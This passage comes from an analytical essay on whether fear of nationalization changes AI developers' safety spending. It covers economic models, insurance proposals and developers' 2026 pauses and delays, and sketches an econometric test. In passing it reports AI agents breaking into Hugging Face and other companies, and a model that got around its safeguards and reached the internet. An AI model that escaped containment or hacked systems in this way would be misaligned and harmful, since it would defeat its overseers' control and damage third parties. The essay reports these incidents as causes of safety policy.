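The preemption effect also changes when the risk of a takeover recurs each year, because owners who prevent one this year may still lose the company next year. The amount they would pay to lower the risk then depends on the starting risk, which made no difference when there was only one chance of a takeover. Suppose a company earns $140 billion a year and its owners would get no compensation. Cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would make the company worth about $106 billion more to them, but cutting it from 15 percent to 14 percent would add only about $23 billion. Unless safety work lowers a high risk much more easily than a low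 one, owners have less reason to spend on prevention as a takeover becomes more likely.

The preemption effect stops once owners think nationalization is certain. Suppose they know the state will take over in three years without paying for safety work. A benefit that starts now is worth 2.6m to them, and one that starts after the takeover is worth nothing. Britain's coal owners were in roughly this position after the 1945 election, though they expected compensation. Managers who hope the state will keep them on may still care about their reputation, which gives them a reason to do safety work that officials can see, but little reason to start research that will finish under someone else.

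Insurance could bring forward some of the return on safety spending. Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. The insurer would inspect each company's safety work and charge careless companies more. If better internal monitoring cut a developer's premium by $100 million a year, the saving would be worth $400 million at a 15 percent takeover risk. The same yearly saving would be worth only about $190 million if it came from avoiding accidents three or more years ahead.

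American nuclear operators jointly own an insurer that uses INPO's inspections to set its premiums. But another insurer covered the plants before Three Mile Island, and the accident happened anyway. Trout, whose employer insures AI systems but did not fund this research, concedes that insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers or settled for box-ticking. Insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, so it helps only if the inspections are good enough to make up for that.

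### Owners who care what the state does next

Owners who value the public benefit of safety work might even spend more if they expect a takeover, because a state that merged the leading developers into one project could apply one company's safety methods to every advanced model in the country.

In the earlier example, owners who valued the public benefit spent $2.25 billion with no takeover risk and $1.44 billion with a 30 percent risk, if the benefit survived the takeover unchanged. If one project replaced five companies and made the benefit five times as large, they would spend $3.24 billion at the same 30 percent risk. The risk would raise their spending only if the takeover made the benefit more than three times as large. If they thought government scientists would soon do the same research anyway, their own work would add much less after the takeover, and they would spend less on it.

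*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives some idea of which safety methods could survive nationalization. Drawing on expert interviews, it describes how the US government could run a single project to build AGI safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Each safety research agenda would have its own team. The examples include two agendas that companies started. One is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The other is superalignment, OpenAI's programme for controlling systems more intelligent than people.

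The proposal also treats companies' safety frameworks as precedents for deciding when staff must report on a model's abilities. At the time, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. But Hastings-Woodhouse considers the frameworks too vague for a government project and wants better-defined thresholds, so the project might use a developer's rules mainly as a starting point.

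These are recommendations, and a government racing a rival state could ignore them. Private ownership doesn't guarantee that research continues either. OpenAI had already disbanded its superalignment team, which Trout cites as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. Owners who care about the outcome therefore need to compare what the state would do with what they and their successors would do. Even without a takeover, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might not protect Anthropic's safety work if those owners lost control of the company. thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

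A state that nationalized an AI developer might find it harder to keep the staff than the methods. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. If many researchers left, the state would keep their code and papers but lose much of what they knew about using them. Owners who expected this would have reason to spend more on safety work that others could take over, such as well-documented tests and published methods, and less on projects that only a few people could finish.

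Owners of this kind may also have less reason to prevent a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that found companies might be unable to protect model weights from determined foreign states without government help. A founder who feared theft most might welcome more state control, at least if the state left the research teams in place.

### Promises to leave the owners alone

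A government could also try to remove the fear of a takeover. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders worldwide should develop AGI under government regulation. The US government would pledge not to nationalize these companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign investors to sell. Bostrom would prefer to put these promises into laws and treaties, though he thinks informal pledges would be better than nothing.

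He doesn't model safety spending, but the effect follows from the earlier examples. Owners who believed the promise would again expect the full private return on long-term work and would stop spending to prevent a takeover. Spending would rise from $0.49 billion to $1 billion if the owners had been unable to influence the risk, but fall from $2.89 billion to $1 billion if they had been spending heavily to reduce it.

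The loss might be smaller in practice, because under Bostrom's plan the government could still stop a company from releasing unsafe products, or halt development until it met certain standards. A developer that could lose a year's sales for failing a safety test would have a reason to pass it, even if it were in no danger of losing the company.

Bostrom considers AGI companies more tempting targets for nationalization than ordinary defence contractors, because they might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AI developer could spend money on lobbying and hiring former officials instead of on safety, and if officials responded better to lobbying than to safety work, the preemption effect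 would do little for the public. Wide share ownership also protects a company, because politically influential investors would lose money if it were seized.

Some ways of reassuring investors could make the models less safe. Bostrom suggests that companies might keep data centres and model weights in several countries, as far as security allows, so that no single government could seize everything. Each extra site would give thieves another place to steal the weights. He also suggests remote switches that would let a group of foreign countries shut down the data centres if the US government seized the company. These would help only if attackers couldn't use them too.

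## What AI developers have spent on safety as takeover talk grew

If fear of a takeover changed safety spending in 2026, the change should show up in developers' computing budgets, staff numbers and release dates. No leading developer seems to publish audited figures for any of these. Most available figures come from announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026, and outsiders could rarely check them.

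### Computing power and staff

The most specific figure comes from OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power it needed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The share of OpenAI's total computing power that this represents depends on how much of its work is monitored. If the company monitored all of it, every 100 units of ordinary computing would need 20 more, so monitoring would take a sixth of the total. If it monitored only the riskiest 30 percent, monitoring would take less than 6 percent.

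OpenAI's 2023 pledge on superintelligence is also easy to misread. The company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligence. That is about 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled annually, the pledge would take about 0.6 percent of it in the fourth year. OpenAI later disbanded the team responsible. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarizes a New Yorker profile from the spring of 2026, adds that the company allegedly scaled back other safety measures. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety.

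The only safety share Anthropic has published covers its research computing in a single week of July. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent $7.3 billion. At that pace, the company could halve the share it gives to safety and still spend as many dollars on it as before. The cut effect could therefore occur even in a company whose safety budget is rising.

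Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said on 30 November that more than 100 others would follow, including senior team leaders. The dozens came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers, so the move also took people away from capability work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, so 100 people are about 2 percent of the company. They are a larger share of its technical staff, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people worked on safety before.

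### Delays

Delays that developers accept for safety are easier to track, because companies usually announce them. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei was closing a funding round at the time, and competitors were about to release new models. He held the model back for nearly a week of tests, which found it less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on Bloomberg.

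The delays of 2026 were longer. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said this pause set it back against competitors (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). At the end of that month it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

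Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also decided that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes later models more capable, though it can use it for other purposes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays "costly".

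A six-week delay of Anthropic's next model would cost roughly $0.8 billion, assuming the model would raise revenue by 10 percent and customers don't make up for the lost sales later. This is based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion for six weeks. The 100 reassigned employees would together cost $0.2 billion a year if each costs $2 million. Owners who stood to lose $400 billion in a takeover would gain by paying $0.8 billion if the delay lowered the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. The delay is therefore affordable as protection against a takeover, but that doesn't mean the company delayed the model for that reason.

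Much less is known about other developers. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the company's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the whole industry needn't slow down. In late October thezvi wrote that Google's new model, Argon, was still in its evaluation period, which may refer to the government's 30-day window rather than a delay Google chose.

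### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its safety commitments in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required specific safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place at once, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release, as Infobae explained in 2025. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the broader pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, because it didn't want to slow its development.

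The new policy took effect three days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to lift its limits on military use. The timing is weak evidence for the cut effect, that is, for owners who expected compulsion having stopped making expensive promises. The reason reported at the time is a simpler explanation, and a company is unlikely to rewrite its main safety policy in the few days after an ultimatum. The dispute also gave Anthropic no reason to keep the pledge, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and had not asked for slower development.

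Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Staff could hold managers to the old pledge, whereas Amodei decides when the current delay ends. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Owners who wanted to reassure officials at the lowest cost might well prefer this arrangement, because they could announce a delay when officials were paying attention and end it when officials weren't. Owners unsure which measures worked would also prefer it.

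### How much would be enough

These figures don't show whether a developer spends enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the starting case, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and the danger is a permanent loss of human control. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this risk from then on, so research done early lowers it for more of the period.

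In the main scenario, the starting split has a 75 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. If a regulator instead made customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would have had during those 18 months and moved the computing power to safety research, especially at the beginning, the probability would fall to 51 percent. If the probability started at 25 percent, the same change would lower it to 14 percent.

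Gan takes the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He describes the results as conditional on judgments about risk. They are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output himself. The paper compares ways of paying for extra safety research without singling out one correct share.

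In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others, whom Gan cites, proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's starting split, research receives 55 percent of all computing power, and 5 of those 55 points go to safety, or about 9 percent of the research share. Raising that to a third without taking computing power from customers would give safety about 18 percent of the total and leave about 37 percent for capability research.

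This would slow capability research less than one might expect. In Gan's model its speed is proportional to

(xK)^ε

where x is its share of computing power, K is the total, and ε is one half in the scenario. Cutting x from 50 to 37 percent would reduce the speed to √(0.37/0.50), or about 86 percent of what it was. The square root reflects an assumption that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in research. If ε were closer to 1, the slowdown would be nearly as large as the cut.

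Gan also asks whether the computing power for more safety research should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and it also delays the day when customers can use the computing power that research no longer needs. In his baseline, capability research is the better source if customers would end up with less than 63.5 percent of the computing power afterwards. The answer also depends on how much research a developer does now. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level Gan finds capability research the better source in any case. This favours postponing a training run, as Anthropic did, over serving fewer customers.

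A low safety share is not evidence of the cut effect, because owners consider mostly their own losses and would spend less than Gan's regulator wanted even without any talk of nationalization.

### The order of events

The order of events is more useful. If the preemption effect were strong, safety spending should have risen soon after the government began threatening developers in February.

| 2026 | Government pressure | Incidents at developers | Safety conduct |
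|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Pentagon threatens Anthropic with compulsion; executives talk of nationalization | | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| June | Trump suggests equity stakes; Commerce restricts two Anthropic models | | Anthropic withdraws both models under the order |
| July–August | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic and Meta report break-ins | OpenAI pauses some training and adds monitoring |
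| September | Companies sign the White House accord | An OpenAI model reaches the internet; Google reports break-ins | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back a model; Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators |
| November | Government defends its designation of Anthropic in court | | Anthropic delays pretraining and moves staff; OpenAI takes a similar step |

The announced increases in safety spending followed the incidents rather than the threats. Anthropic faced the most direct threats, in February and June, but OpenAI was the first to pause, a month after its own agents attacked another company. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August.

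This counts against a strong preemption effect but doesn't rule out a weaker one. An incident like the July break-in also makes a takeover more likely, so owners who feared a takeover would have reacted to the break-in too. Beaumont notes that OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, and the timing suggests that fear of the government influenced the decision. However, the Wall Street Journal had already reported the delay, so it is less likely that OpenAI timed the announcement for the meeting.

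### What executives say about their reasons

No executive seems to have publicly named fear of a government takeover as a reason for safety spending. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He wanted every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. In November he said publicly that no incident had prompted Anthropic's own delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard.

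OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day, comes closest to acknowledging the state's interest. They write that countries have a "growing stake" in developing the most capable systems, but they are describing different ways of looking at AI development and don't give this as a reason for OpenAI's safety measures.

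Executives' silence about whether the prospect of nationalization affects their safety spending is weak evidence that it doesn't, because they would have good reason to hide such a motive. If a company admitted to doing safety work to keep the government away, the work would look like public relations. Admitting that it had cut safety research because it might be nationalized would be worse.

Developers' policy requests give a little more evidence about what they fear. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block the training and release of dangerous models, which would give the state legal control over some of Anthropic's most important decisions. He wouldn't ask for this if he feared all state control, but he might if he feared unpredictable control, because a law with published thresholds would be easier to live with than an order like the one in June.

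### Other explanations

The summer's security incidents best explain OpenAI's measures. A company trying to prevent more of them would spend on hardened research environments and wider monitoring. OpenAI itself gave this reason, saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Safety research may also have become more productive. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from models too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In the earlier model, this raises V′(s), the value of another dollar of safety work, so owners would spend more whatever they thought about nationalization. Faster progress has a similar effect. The Associated Press reported METR's estimate that Anthropic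 was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The public share sale probably had the opposite effect. Common Dreams argues that quarterly guidance to shareholders and non-cancelable computing contracts give a company a strong incentive not to pause. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its listing, when its value had already fallen from a first-day peak of $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. That was an awkward time to announce a costly delay, but the sale had just raised $81 billion, so Anthropic could easily afford it. OpenAI had paused twice without any listed shares.

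Anthropic's measures closely match what a developer expecting regulation would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them first steps towards following the law he proposes, which would include embedded evaluators and limits on using new models to build their successors. He was pressing for faster policy before the summer's incidents, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A developer that expects a rule can spread the cost by complying early, and it may also persuade legislators to copy its practices.

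Competition limits how far a company will go on safety by itself. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, according to Diario TI, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

Competition can also raise safety spending. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

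Staff also affect spending from inside the company. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Safety researchers had been leaving the company for years, and some had founded Anthropic, so managers had reason to listen.

### A test that could separate the causes

An economist with the right data could compare developers before and after news that made a takeover more likely, much as Hausman compared nuclear plants before and after their sale. The basic equation would be

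S_it = a_i + b_t + β(E_i × N_t) + θI_it + u_it

S_it is the share of computing power that developer i gives to safety in week t. The term a_i removes lasting differences between developers, and b_t removes anything that affected all developers in the same week, such as a new law. E_i is 1 for developers exposed to the news and 0 for the others, and N_t is 1 after the news and 0 before it. I_it records whether the developer has recently had an incident of its own, and u_it is everything else. β, the quantity of interest, is how much more the share changed at exposed developers than at the others after the news.

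If the exposed developers raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 6 to 7 percent, while the others raised theirs from 6 to 6.5 percent, β would be half a percentage point. Computing power is a better measure than staff here because a manager can reallocate it within days.

A single β for all safety work could hide the predicted effects, because the cut effect and the preemption effect might cancel if both were strong. The researcher should therefore estimate β separately for visible work, hidden work that produces results quickly, and hidden work that takes years to produce results. Fear of a takeover should raise spending on visible work and reduce it on slow hidden work. Security incidents should mostly raise spending on monitoring and containment.

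Trump's remark of 5 June is a good candidate for the news event because it named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and no incident at a developer seems to have prompted it. Google, Meta and Microsoft could serve as the comparison group. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models a week later, and the attack on Hugging Face came in the second week of July. This leaves about five weeks of clean data for OpenAI and xAI, and only one week for Anthropic. The February ultimatum gives more than three months of clean data, but for only one exposed company.

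Six developers is also a very small sample. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if the remark had no effect, the three named companies would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the three largest increases. The test can't give a stronger result than that from this one event. For February, when only Anthropic was exposed, the corresponding chance is 1 in 6. The result would be believable only if several events showed the same pattern.

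The comparison companies may also be affected. Google's managers could reasonably conclude that a government willing to take a stake in OpenAI might also want one in their laboratory. If they changed their safety spending in the same direction as OpenAI, β would be too small.

### The missing figures

The test needs weekly figures for safety computing and staff, checked by an outside auditor, and a common definition of safety work. Gan warns that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research by looking at how a company uses its chips, so a developer could raise its reported safety share by relabelling projects.

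Researchers would also need to know when companies learned of incidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. If Google knew earlier, it may have responded before the disclosure, and a test that used the September date would attribute that response to the wrong cause.

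Embedded evaluators could supply some of this information. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wrote that without such evaluators it is "difficult for the public to trust" what AI companies say about safety. But thezvi reports that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also expects that any developer could manipulate a legally required risk report if it wanted to.

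Even complete spending records would not show what owners and managers believed about a takeover. If β were zero, either they expected no takeover, or they expected one and the two effects cancelled out. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need board papers or confidential surveys asking executives how likely they thought a takeover was and what they expected the state to pay.
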